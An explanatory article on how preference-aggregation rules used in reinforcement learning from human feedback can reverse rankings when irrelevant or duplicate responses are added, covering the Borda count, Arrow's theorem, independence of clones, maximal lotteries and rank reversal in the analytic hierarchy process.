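# Irrelevant alternatives and rank reversal when aggregating preferences over AI behaviors

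## What does it mean for an irrelevant response to change the winner?

Developers settle much of an AI system's behavior by asking annotators to compare several candidate responses to the same request, then combining their preferences into a score or a ranking. Economists and political theorists call this combining step preference aggregation, and they studied it in elections and committees long before anyone applied it to chatbots. One old difficulty is that adding or removing a candidate can change which of the others comes first, even though every judge still thinks the same of those others. The menu is the set of options compared at one time, and a rank reversal is a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third.

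Suppose five annotators compare two answers to a question on which a chatbot could take a side. The direct answer takes a side, while the balanced answer sets out the case for each. Three annotators prefer the direct answer and two prefer the balanced one, so the direct answer wins. Someone then adds a third response, a padded answer that makes the same points as the balanced one in more words. All five annotators rank the padded answer below the balanced one. Three rank the responses direct, balanced, padded, and the other two rank them balanced, padded, direct.

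Suppose the developer combines these rankings using the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

| Response | Points from the two annotators | Points from the three annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Direct | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Padded | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The balanced answer now wins, 7 to 6, although nobody has changed how they rank it against the direct answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the same votes for three colors, where blue corresponds to the direct answer, red to the balanced one and green to the padded one.

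The winner changes because the padded answer widens the point gap between the other two in some annotators' rankings. With only the direct and balanced answers, each annotator gives their favorite a one-point lead, so the direct answer wins three to two. The two annotators who dislike the direct answer rank the padded answer between the other two, so each now gives the balanced answer a two-point lead over the direct one, for a total of four points. The three who like the direct answer still rank it immediately above the balanced one, so their leads still total three. The direct answer would beat either rival head to head by three votes to two, but the balanced answer overtakes it on points because all five annotators rank it above its padded copy.

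"Irrelevant" has a technical meaning here. When two options are compared, every other option is irrelevant, however much people care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports an objection to this usage by the political scientist Gerry Mackie. In the 2000 United States presidential election, Ralph Nader was on the ballot with George W. Bush and Al Gore, so he was a relevant alternative in any ordinary sense, and it is odd to call voters' opinions of him irrelevant to the contest between Bush and Gore.

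Something similar is true of the padded answer. Two annotators prefer this long-winded copy to the direct answer, and nobody ranks the balanced answer last. A developer might reasonably want to know both facts, but the annotators held those attitudes before the padded answer was added. One can argue for either winner, but it is much harder to justify making the choice between them depend on whether a third response was in the batch.

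### From annotators to a trained model

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. Annotators see a prompt with two responses, and each picks a favorite. The developer uses these picks, called preference data, to train a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single numerical score. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In this last step the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give.

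The link between picks and scores is normally the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response *a* one score, *r*(*a*), and sets the chance that an annotator prefers *a* to *b* at

P(*a* over *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)).

The logarithm of the odds that *a* beats *b* equals *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). If three annotators in five prefer the direct answer to the balanced one, the odds are 3 to 2, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 between the two scores. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator chose.

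A leaderboard uses the same kind of judgments to rank whole models instead of single responses. The Bradley–Terry model can be used there too, since it is also the basis of the Elo ratings used in chess, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out.

A reward model gives each response a single number, so once trained, it orders any two responses the same way regardless of which others are available. But the other responses can affect those numbers during training. Maura-Rivero and colleagues restate a proof that standard reward learning orders responses as the Borda count does, and they tested the color example on a small language model with 2,048 simulated comparisons. With only red and blue as options, the trained model chose blue, as the majority did. With green added, it chose red almost every time.

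### Three conditions under one name

Many researchers say such a result violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA), but the phrase covers at least three different requirements.

The most famous independence condition comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy it together with his other conditions. It compares two possible sets of opinions that the same people could hold about a fixed set of options. If each person orders *x* and *y* the same way in both, then the group's order of *x* and *y* must also be the same in both, even if opinions about the other options differ. *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* (Blin, 1976) suggests "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name.

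The Borda count fails this condition, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose all three responses stay on the menu, but the two annotators who favor the balanced answer now think less of the padded one and rank the responses balanced, direct, padded. The direct answer then has 8 points, the balanced answer 7 and the padded answer none. The winner has changed because two annotators revised their opinion of the padded answer, even though no one changed their order of the other two.

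Menu independence, also known as contraction consistency, instead holds opinions fixed and varies the menu. It requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. If *C*(*Y*) is the set of options chosen from a menu *Y*, and *Z* is a smaller menu inside *Y*, then anything in *C*(*Y*) that is also in *Z* must belong to *C*(*Z*). Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, illustrate the requirement with a story they credit to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner chooses apple pie over blueberry, learns that cherry is also available, and switches to blueberry.

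The padded-answer example breaks this condition. The balanced answer wins on the menu of three, but removing the padded answer, which lost, makes the direct answer win.

The developer can "take away" the padded answer in two ways. One is to erase it from every ranking and count again, in which case the direct answer wins 3 to 2. The other is to keep the original points and declare the padded answer ineligible, in which case the balanced answer still leads 7 to 6. Holliday and Pacuit call these the local and global ways of choosing, respectively, and show that the Borda count violates menu independence only under the local one. Under the global one, the scores stay the same, so removing a loser cannot change the winner.

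A trained reward model is in the global position. Removing a response after training does not change the other responses' scores, so a developer who tests for menu effects this way will find none. To see the effect, the developer has to remove the response from the preference data and retrain the model.

Luce's axiom, named for the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, is a statement about chance. Let P(*x* | *Y*) be the probability that a randomly drawn person picks *x* from the menu *Y*. The axiom holds that the ratio of two such probabilities does not depend on what else is on the menu:

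P(*x* | *Y*) / P(*x*′ | *Y*) = P(*x* | *Y*′) / P(*x*′ | *Y*′)

for any two menus *Y* and *Y*′ that contain both options. The Bradley–Terry model, extended to longer menus in the usual way, has this property built in. The probability of picking a response becomes e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole menu, and in the ratio of two such probabilities the sum cancels.

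Xu and colleagues use three words to show why independence of irrelevant alternatives is a bad assumption about text. Suppose half of a population likes dogs and half likes cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half of the choices. A model that fits these choices gives the two words equal scores. If "feline" is added, it gets the same score as "cat" because it means the same thing, and the model predicts that each word will get a third of the choices. But people who like dogs have no reason to switch, so "dog" should keep its half while "cat" and "feline" split the other half. Since almost any sentence has a paraphrase that readers would find equally good, Xu and colleagues conclude that people's preferences over text do not satisfy the axiom.

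The five annotators also violate Luce's condition, but not for the direct and balanced answers, which trade places under the Borda count. If we pick an annotator at random and ask for a favorite, the odds of direct over balanced are 3 to 2 whether or not the padded answer is included, because the padded answer is nobody's favorite. The violation is between the direct and padded answers. The odds of direct over padded are 3 to 2 when only those two are offered, and 3 to 0 when the balanced answer is added.

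Distinguishing these conditions resolves an apparent contradiction in the research on RLHF. Xu and colleagues criticize current methods for assuming IIA, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticize them for violating it. Both are right, because they use the term for different things. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's axiom, a property of the formula that predicts people's choices. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mean a property of the whole process that turns people's preferences into the trained model's behavior, and an appendix to their paper explains the difference in terminology. Their formal definition is Arrow's, which keeps the menu fixed and lets opinions change, but their experiment tests menu independence, because it adds a color and keeps opinions fixed. Their criticism still holds, because the Borda count fails both conditions.

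Arrow contributed to this confusion. To motivate the condition, he described an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filed their rankings. He argued that the election should be decided by "blotting out completely the dead candidate's name" from each list and choosing among the survivors. But in this example, the set of candidates shrinks while the voters' opinions stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the example "misses its mark", and Blin writes of a misunderstanding that Arrow "himself helped create".

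In a second example of Arrow's, two voters rank four candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. With four points for first place down to one for last, *x* beats *z* by 10 to 8. If *y* is removed and the remaining candidates get three points down to one, *x* and *z* tie at 7. So *x*'s lead depended on *y*, a candidate every voter ranked below *x*, much as the balanced answer's lead depends on the padded one.

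Scholars still disagree about whether Arrow was confused. Holliday and Pacuit read the story of the dead candidate as an argument for the local way of choosing, which a committee can adopt with any voting rule, including the Borda count. On that reading, the story supports neither Arrow's condition nor menu independence. They also suggest that Arrow may have had in mind the stronger requirement that the group's order of two options should depend only on how people order those two, whatever else is on the menu. Under that requirement, the local and global ways of choosing always give the same result.

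### A menu drawn by sampling

The set of candidates in an election is not entirely arbitrary, because candidates decide to run and parties nominate them. It also rarely changes after polling day through a candidate's death. For a language model, Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the full set of options for a prompt to be every possible response up to some maximum length, which is more text than any group of annotators could read. Annotators judge only a handful of responses, which one or more language models have produced partly at random. A second draw for the same prompt would give a different handful.

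Near-copies are common in such a draw. A model that tends to pad its answers will produce many padded ones, even though the annotators didn't request them. The engineers who collect the data also decide how many responses to show at a time, which models write them and how much randomness to allow, and they may base these decisions on cost or variety. These decisions can change the result. In one test by Xu and colleagues, changing the mix of two models' responses in each query reversed which model's answers the reward model scored higher, although the majority's preference between them stayed the same. For the five annotators, whether the finished chatbot takes a side or sets out both could depend on whether the sample happened to include a long-winded copy of one answer.

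## Can any voting rule be immune to irrelevant alternatives?

Under the Borda count, a padded answer decided the contest between two others. An example with three voters shows the limits of searching for a better rule. In rankings that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use as a test case, Ana ranks three colors red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. These majority preferences form a loop, now called a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

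Suppose a voting rule picks red from the three colors. Removing blue then makes red lose to green, 2 to 1. If the rule picks blue, removing green makes blue lose to red, and if it picks green, removing red makes green lose to blue. Declaring a three-way tie doesn't help, because menu independence would then require both colors in every pair to remain winners, and one color in every pair loses. So any rule that follows the majority between two options must sometimes reverse its result when a third option is removed, however it chooses among three.

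A rule can avoid this only by ranking some pair of options against the majority's preference. The Borda count does this in the padded-answer example if nobody recounts the points after the padded answer is removed.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the majority should decide pairs. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of a fixed list of options into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions in their modern form:

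- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that people might hold.
- Social ordering: the result is a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Arrow's independence condition: the group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.

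With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Ana, Bob and Carla's rankings show where the conditions conflict. Suppose the rule puts red above blue, as Ana and Bob do. (If it follows Carla instead, she has already overruled the other two.) If green goes above blue, Bob has overruled the others, because only he prefers green to blue. If green goes level with blue or lower, it is also below red, and Ana has overruled the others, because only she prefers red to green. If it is Ana, the independence condition requires the rule to rank red above green whenever she prefers red and the other two prefer green, regardless of where anyone ranks blue.

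Ana's power then extends to other pairs. Suppose Ana ranks the colors red, green, blue, while Bob and Carla both put green first and order the other two as they like. Red ranks above green because Ana prevails on that pair, and green ranks above blue because all three people agree. So red must rank above blue, even if Bob and Carla both prefer blue to red. Similar steps show that Ana prevails on every pair, which makes Ana a dictator. A full proof also has to deal with ties and larger groups, but it likewise shrinks the group that gets its way until one person is left.

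Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed list of options, so it doesn't directly cover adding or removing a response. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, state a counterpart that does. They replace Arrow's condition with menu independence, which they trace to John Nash. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, no rule can satisfy menu independence while also treating all voters alike and all options alike, respecting unanimous preferences, using only rankings, and producing a definite winner except in rare ties.

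### How the common rules fail

When the economist Nicolaus Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) reports that he won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. The class used plurality voting, in which each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. If all of Charlotte's supporters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten Tideman 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot, so plurality violates menu independence. It also violates Arrow's condition. If two of Charlotte's supporters had come to prefer Michelle to Charlotte, Michelle would have beaten Tideman 14 to 13, even though nobody had changed how they ranked Michelle against Tideman.

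A similar rival hurts an option under plurality but can help it under the Borda count. Tideman notes that a candidate gains under Borda when every voter ranks another candidate immediately below it. The balanced answer gains from the padded one in this way.

Condorcet had complained about the Borda count two centuries earlier. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, recounts Condorcet's example, in which 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but the Borda count gives Paul 109 points, Peter 101 and Jack 33. An option's Borda score is the sum of its votes against each opponent, so Paul's larger margin over Jack, 69 to 12, outweighs his narrow loss to Peter. If Jack were removed, Peter would win. Condorcet objected that the method "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments".

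An option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, as Peter does, is a Condorcet winner. If a rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, a loser dropping out doesn't change the result, because the winner still beats everyone left. Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule meets all their conditions as long as the rankings people might hold cannot form a cycle like Ana, Bob and Carla's. Majority rule also meets the conditions wherever any other rule does.

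When the majorities cycle, a majority-based rule has to overrule one of them. Young reconstructs Condorcet's solution, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. In one example, 60 voters compare three policies for reducing crime. Hiring police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats hiring police by 35 to 25. The best-supported ranking puts longer sentences first, training second, and hiring police third, with 104 of the 180 pairwise votes. If training is withdrawn, the rule instead ranks hiring police above longer sentences.

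Condorcet might not have seen this as a fault. He thought of voters as fallible judges of which policy really is best. On that view, the votes about training are indirect evidence about the other two policies, and ignoring them wastes information. This defense is more plausible for a question with a correct answer than for a matter of taste.

### Weaker guarantees

Tideman proposed a weaker condition than full independence, called independence of clones. He defined a set of clones as two or more options, but not the whole menu, such that no voter ranks an outside option between them or level with one of them. The balanced and padded answers are clones because three annotators rank both below the direct answer and the other two rank both above it. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set or whether a given outside option wins.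 The Borda count fails this condition because removing the padded answer changes the winner from the balanced answer to the direct answer.

Only two of the 13 existing rules Tideman examined passed. One was the alternative vote, also known as instant-runoff voting. If no option has a majority of first places, it eliminates the option with the fewest and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. When a clone is eliminated, its votes go to another clone, so splitting votes among clones loses nothing. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer later proved that no other runoff rule based on position scores has a property of this kind. But the alternative vote can eliminate a Condorcet winner in an early round. The other rule declares a tie whenever the majorities cycle at the top.

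Tideman therefore proposed a new rule, ranked pairs. It goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept. For the five annotators, it first ranks balanced above padded, because balanced won 5 to 0, and then ranks direct above both, because direct beat each of them 3 to 2. The direct answer wins with or without the padded one. Tideman could prove independence of clones only when certain ties were absent. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, removed this restriction with a special way of breaking ties.

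| Rule | Arrow's condition | Menu independence | Independence of clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Fails | Fails when similar options split first places | Fails |
| Borda count | Fails | Fails when a third option widens a point gap | Fails |
| Alternative vote | Fails | Fails when a Condorcet winner goes out early | Holds |
| Condorcet's ranking rule | Fails only if majorities cycle | Fails only if majorities cycle | Fails |
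| Ranked pairs | Fails only if majorities cycle | Fails only if majorities cycle | Holds with suitable tie-breaking |

Adding clones can change the winner under Condorcet's ranking rule, because the rule adds up votes across pairs of candidates and clones make it count the same votes more than once. In one of Tideman's examples, *A* beats *B* by 18 votes, *B* beats *C* by 16 and *C* beats *A* by 14. The rule overrides the smallest majority, *C*'s over *A*, so *A* comes first. If one clone of *A* and one of *C* are added, the *C*s beat the *A*s in four contests, for a total margin of 56. The *A*s beat *B* in two contests, for a total of 36, and *B* beats the *C*s in two, for a total of 32. The smallest total is now *B*'s over the *C*s, so the rule overrides that instead and *C* comes first.

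The same rule does satisfy a weaker condition, which Young calls local independence. If some options are adjacent in the group ranking, their order must stay the same when all the others are removed. In the crime example, training is ranked between sentences and police, and it keeps its order relative to each when the other is removed. Sentences and police swap when training is removed, which the condition allows because they aren't adjacent. The Borda count violates local independence. It ranks the policies sentences, police, training, with 69, 58 and 53 points, but police and training swap when sentences are removed.

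A rule can also be immune to options outside the Smith set, or top cycle, which is the smallest group of options that each beat everything outside the group by a majority. Removing an outside option leaves the group unchanged, so it cannot affect a rule that depends only on contests within the group. In the padded-answer example, the top cycle contains only the direct answer, so the other two are irrelevant. All three colors are in the top cycle in Ana, Bob and Carla's case, so the guarantee gives no protection there. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest choosing a member of the top cycle at random, but if every member has the same chance, adding clones of an option makes it more likely that the option or one of its clones wins. Tideman's remedy for ties was to draw a voter at random and pick the tied option that voter ranks highest.

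Of these guarantees, independence of clones seems the most useful for text. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) point out that near-duplicates are easy to add when the candidates are drafts of a document or versions of a language model. They also note that the guarantee doesn't determine which clone should win. In one of their examples, the alternative vote elects one of two clones although 9 of the 12 voters prefer the other. A developer using such a rule could still end up with a long-winded version of the right answer. Berker and colleagues show that one variant of ranked pairs meets the guarantee and, when a clone wins, elects the one that would win a vote among the clones alone.

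Tideman's definition is also strict. The balanced and padded answers stop being clones if even one annotator ranks the direct answer between them, and with thousands of annotators, somebody probably will. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) therefore relaxes the definition to cover responses that are close in content and that all annotators value nearly alike.

### Escapes and what they cost

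One way to avoid the problem the theorems describe is to rule out the rankings that cause it. People's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from that person's favorite point on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, pairwise majorities always form a ranking, with the median voter's favorite at the top. No line fits the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, because each color is somebody's last choice, and the middle option of three is never anyone's last choice when preferences are single-peaked.

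The five annotators' preferences do fit on a single line, with the balanced answer in the middle, but the Borda count still reverses its ranking on their votes. So this condition only helps a developer who uses a majority-based rule. It also depends on luck, since responses differ in length, tone, accuracy and stance, and annotators may not agree on which of these matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a single line. Annotators who work alone would not get that benefit.

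A second way to avoid this problem is to ask for ratings instead of rankings. If each person grades every option separately and the highest total or median grade wins, adding an option doesn't change the others' grades. With an odd number of graders, ranking options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting.

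This works only if people grade each option the same way regardless of the other options. Suppose the five annotators always give their favorite 10 and their least favorite 0, and space the rest evenly. With only the direct and balanced answers, the direct answer wins 30 to 20. When the padded answer is added, the three annotators who prefer the direct answer raise their grade for the balanced one from 0 to 5, and the balanced answer wins 35 to 30. These totals are exactly five times the Borda scores, so the annotators have unintentionally reproduced the Borda count.

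Even steady graders may not share a scale. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if people's thresholds for each grade can differ widely enough, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Raters may also exaggerate. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a voter who thinks two candidates deserve 8 and 7 but reports 10 and 1 to help the favorite. An annotator paid by the hour has less reason to do this than a voter with a stake in the result, though some annotators may care how a chatbot handles a political question. Grading also doesn't remove the majority cycle. However Ana, Bob and Carla grade the colors, two of them will prefer some other color to the winner.

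A third option is to choose at random. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution that no other beats in expected head-to-head majority margin. Here it gives each color in the cycle a one-third chance. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate this rule, it named each color about a third of the time, whereas standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary color. The drawback is that the same question can get different answers. The result also still depends somewhat on which options are available, because red and green are equally likely when blue is included, but green is always chosen once blue is removed.

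One can also reject Arrow's independence condition itself. Maskin does so in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, arguing that the condition prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another.

### Does the theorem limit training from human feedback?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, treating annotators as voters and a model's outputs as candidates. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule that would let developers align AI systems while respecting democratic norms, which here means treating every annotator equally. Mishra recommends that developers disclose the rule they use.

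Many rules, including plurality, the Borda count and ranked pairs, treat every annotator equally but violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. A developer who cares more about resistance to clones than about local independence will choose a different rule from one with the opposite priorities, and in that sense no rule is uniquely correct. This is a reason to debate which failures matter most for a chatbot, but the theorem doesn't show that a democratic procedure is impossible.

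Mishra also adopts Arrow's assumptions, and RLHF need not share all of them. They require each annotator to rank all the outputs and the rule to produce a full ranking, whereas a chatbot only has to produce a response. Dropping the requirement for a full ranking doesn't remove the difficulty by itself, because the majority-cycle argument is about picking a winner. Collecting ratings or letting the model randomize changes more, but has the drawbacks already described. The theorem also covers every combination of rankings that people could conceivably hold, so it doesn't show how often real annotators' majority preferences form a cycle.

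Majority preferences form a cycle in Mishra's example, although the paper doesn't treat it as one. In the example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45, output 2 beats output 3 by 75 to 25, and output 3 beats output 1 by 70 to 30, so majority rule selects no winner. Output 2 wins under plurality because it has the most first places. Mishra incorrectly writes that plurality selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2.

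The paper's stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, rests on a different theorem. Amartya Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over their own private matters. His proof does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the result holds whether or not a rule satisfies that condition.

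The recommendation to disclose the voting rule is sound even without Arrow's theorem, because different rules can produce different behavior from the same votes. But disclosing the rule alone would not be enough. If the rule were the Borda count, an auditor would also need to know which responses the annotators had compared.

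## Why do multi-criteria scoring methods reverse ranks?

Some developers have annotators or another AI model grade each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness and safety, then combine the grades into one score. Operations researchers use similar techniques, called multi-criteria decision methods, to choose among suppliers, building sites or machines. The criteria take the place of voters, and if each supplied only a ranking, Arrow's theorem would apply to them too. Most of these methods also use the sizes of the scores, so they need a common unit to add points of helpfulness to points of safety. Many of them derive that unit from the options being compared, so it changes when those options change.

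### The analytic hierarchy process

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s, and it remains one of the most popular of these methods. For each criterion, the decision-maker compares the options in pairs and states how many times better one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) puts these ratios in a square table, where *c*ᵢⱼ is the ratio of option *i* to option *j* and *c*ⱼᵢ is its reciprocal. The comparisons are consistent if *c*ᵢⱼ × *c*ⱼₖ = *c*ᵢₖ for all options *i*, *j* and *k*. For example, if A is twice as good as B, and B is three times as good as C, then A must be six times as good as C.

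Consistent comparisons settle how the options' scores relate to one another. People's comparisons are rarely consistent, so Saaty's method uses the table's principal eigenvector, which is a set of scores that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The method then divides the scores on each criterion by their total, so that they add up to 1. The decision-maker compares the criteria in the same way to find their weights, and an option's overall score is a weighted sum:

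S(*i*) = *w*₁*x*ᵢ₁/*T*₁ + *w*₂*x*ᵢ₂/*T*₂ + …

Here *x*ᵢ₁ is option *i*'s score on the first criterion, *w*₁ is that criterion's weight, and *T*₁ is the sum of all the options' scores on that criterion. Every option, including the ones that lose, contributes to these totals.

In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published what became the standard example of rank reversal in AHP. The example uses three equally weighted criteria, and Peng, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reproduce its scores.

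| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall, three options | Overall, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| D (copy of B) | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.289 |

B beats A at first, but adding an exact copy of B makes A win comfortably, even though every comparison among A, B and C stays the same. The copy hurts B here, whereas under the Borda count the padded answer helped the answer it copied.

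The ranks reverse because each score is divided by its column total, and the copy changes those totals. B leads A by 8 points on the first criterion and by 1 on the third, and A leads B by 8 on the second. With three options, the totals on the first two criteria are both 11, so the two 8-point leads cancel out and B ranks higher because of its lead on the third. The copy adds 9 points to the first total and 1 to the second, making them 20 and 12. B's lead on the first criterion is now worth 8/20, and A's lead on the second is worth 8/12.

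A new option can have this effect without being a copy of an existing one. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) starts with two options that tie because one scores 1 and 3 on two equally weighted criteria and the other scores 3 and 1. Adding a third option that scores 2 and 1, which is no better than the second on either criterion, puts the first ahead of the second by 23/60 to 21/60. The ratio between the first two options' overall scores is guaranteed to stay the same only if the new option increases every criterion's total by the same factor.

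Inconsistent comparisons can cause other kinds of reversal. Mazurek and Calvo take an example from a NASA manual, in which astronauts compared 20 capabilities of a planned lunar station. NASA entered a 2 whenever the astronauts judged one capability more important than another, and a 1 for a tie. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the capabilities and replaced every 2 with a 6. A room table then overtook trash removal for third place, although no comparison had changed direction. But the comparisons in Belton and Gear's example and in Schoner's are perfectly consistent, so more careful judgments would not have prevented those reversals.

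### Can a copy rightly lower an option's worth?

In the title of their paper, Belton and Gear called the reversal a shortcoming. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, went further and called AHP's rankings arbitrary. Dyer mainly objected to the assumption that people can weight the criteria without considering the options.

Schoner illustrates the difficulty with a buyer who values house A's location at 20 and its size at 5, and house B's location at 4 and its size at 10. The buyer would say that location matters four times as much as size when thinking of house A, but that size matters two and a half times as much as location when thinking of house B. Schoner proposes asking the buyer to compare the total value of location across all the available houses with the total value of size. Adding a third house changes these totals, but the weights change by exactly enough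 to offset this, so the ratio of house A's value to house B's stays the same.

Saaty and Luis Vargas defended rank reversal as legitimate in 1984, and Patrick Harker later joined them. They argue that adding a copy of an option can rightly lower that option's worth when scarcity matters. *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) retells a story about a woman who slightly prefers one of two hats. When the clerk finds another hat identical to her favorite, she buys the hat she liked less, to avoid the risk of meeting someone in the same one.

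Saaty gives a numerical version of this story in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*. Style has a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. Hat A is three times as stylish as hat B and equally rare, so hat A scores 0.6 and hat B scores 0.4. When a copy of hat A appears, the woman judges hat B six times as rare as hat A, so hat B now scores about 0.5 and hat A about 0.25.

This reversal depends on her new judgment about rareness. If she had still considered the two hats equally rare, hat A would have stayed ahead, 0.37 to 0.26, despite the change in the totals. In Belton and Gear's example, nobody makes a new judgment. So the hat story supports counting rarity as a criterion when people care about it, but it doesn't justify a method that can penalize an option for having a copy when nobody has mentioned rarity.

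Schoner similarly argues that anyone who cares about scarcity should list it as a criterion. Saaty and colleagues reject a criterion for the number of copies because it would make each option's rank depend on all the others. But Saaty's own rareness criterion has that effect too.

Schoner also describes someone who prefers tennis to golf as a summer activity, then discovers hiking and rates it the same as tennis for both enjoyment and exercise. AHP may then rank golf first, although this person would choose either tennis or hiking over golf. Scarcity doesn't seem to explain this reversal.

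The defenders have a better example, which Saaty credits to Ernest Forman. Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, which their company badly needs, so the company values Jack more. It then hires John, who has weaker computer skills than Jack, and now it values Susan more than Jack. This seems reasonable because the company employs all three at once, and a second person with computer skills may add less than the first. But a chatbot usually gives the user only one response, and sampling a near-copy that the user never sees doesn't make that response less useful.

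According to Peng and colleagues, Harker and Vargas objected that option D was just a copy of B. Dyer replied with a near-copy that scores 8, 1 and 8, and A still overtakes B, by 0.370 to 0.301. Peng and colleagues also point out that a scale of whole numbers and their reciprocals can't express B's 9-to-8 advantage over A. When they rounded the comparisons to the nearest values on the scale, adding the near-copy still reversed the order of A and B.

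Both sides accept that a new option can teach people something. In an example of Schoner's, someone comparing family cars on price, comfort and reliability looks at a BMW and realizes that maneuverability matters too. That change of mind would probably last even if the BMW were no longer for sale. In Belton and Gear's example, by contrast, removing D puts B back in first place. Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, calls a reversal justified if the new option leads the decision-maker to reassess the old ones or the importance of the criteria. It is unjustified if the decision-maker had the chance to reassess and changed nothing, but the calculation reversed the order anyway. Belton and Gear's reversal is a defect both by Zalkind's definition and by the test of whether the change lasts once the new option is gone.

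Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, dismisses such examples because they treat uncertain estimates as exact scores. B's original lead over A is small, at less than 0.02, but measurement error can't explain the reversal because both calculations use the same scores for A, B and C.

### What the ideal mode repairs

Belton and Gear suggested dividing the scores on each criterion by the highest score instead of the total. AHP now includes this as its ideal mode, and its users call the original version the distributive mode. In the ideal mode, B beats A by 2.11 to 2.00 before weighting, and adding a copy of B changes neither number because the highest score on each criterion stays the same. Adding any other option also leaves them unchanged, unless it exceeds the highest score on at least one criterion. Zalkind describes the ideal mode as suited to decisions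 with unlimited resources and the distributive mode as suited to those with limited resources.

A new option can still reverse the order if it has the highest score on a criterion. Suppose someone adds an option that scores 12, 1 and 1 instead of the copy. B's 9 is no longer the highest score on the first criterion, so it adds 0.75 to B's total instead of 1. A now leads B by 1.97 to 1.86, even though the new option comes third with 1.22.

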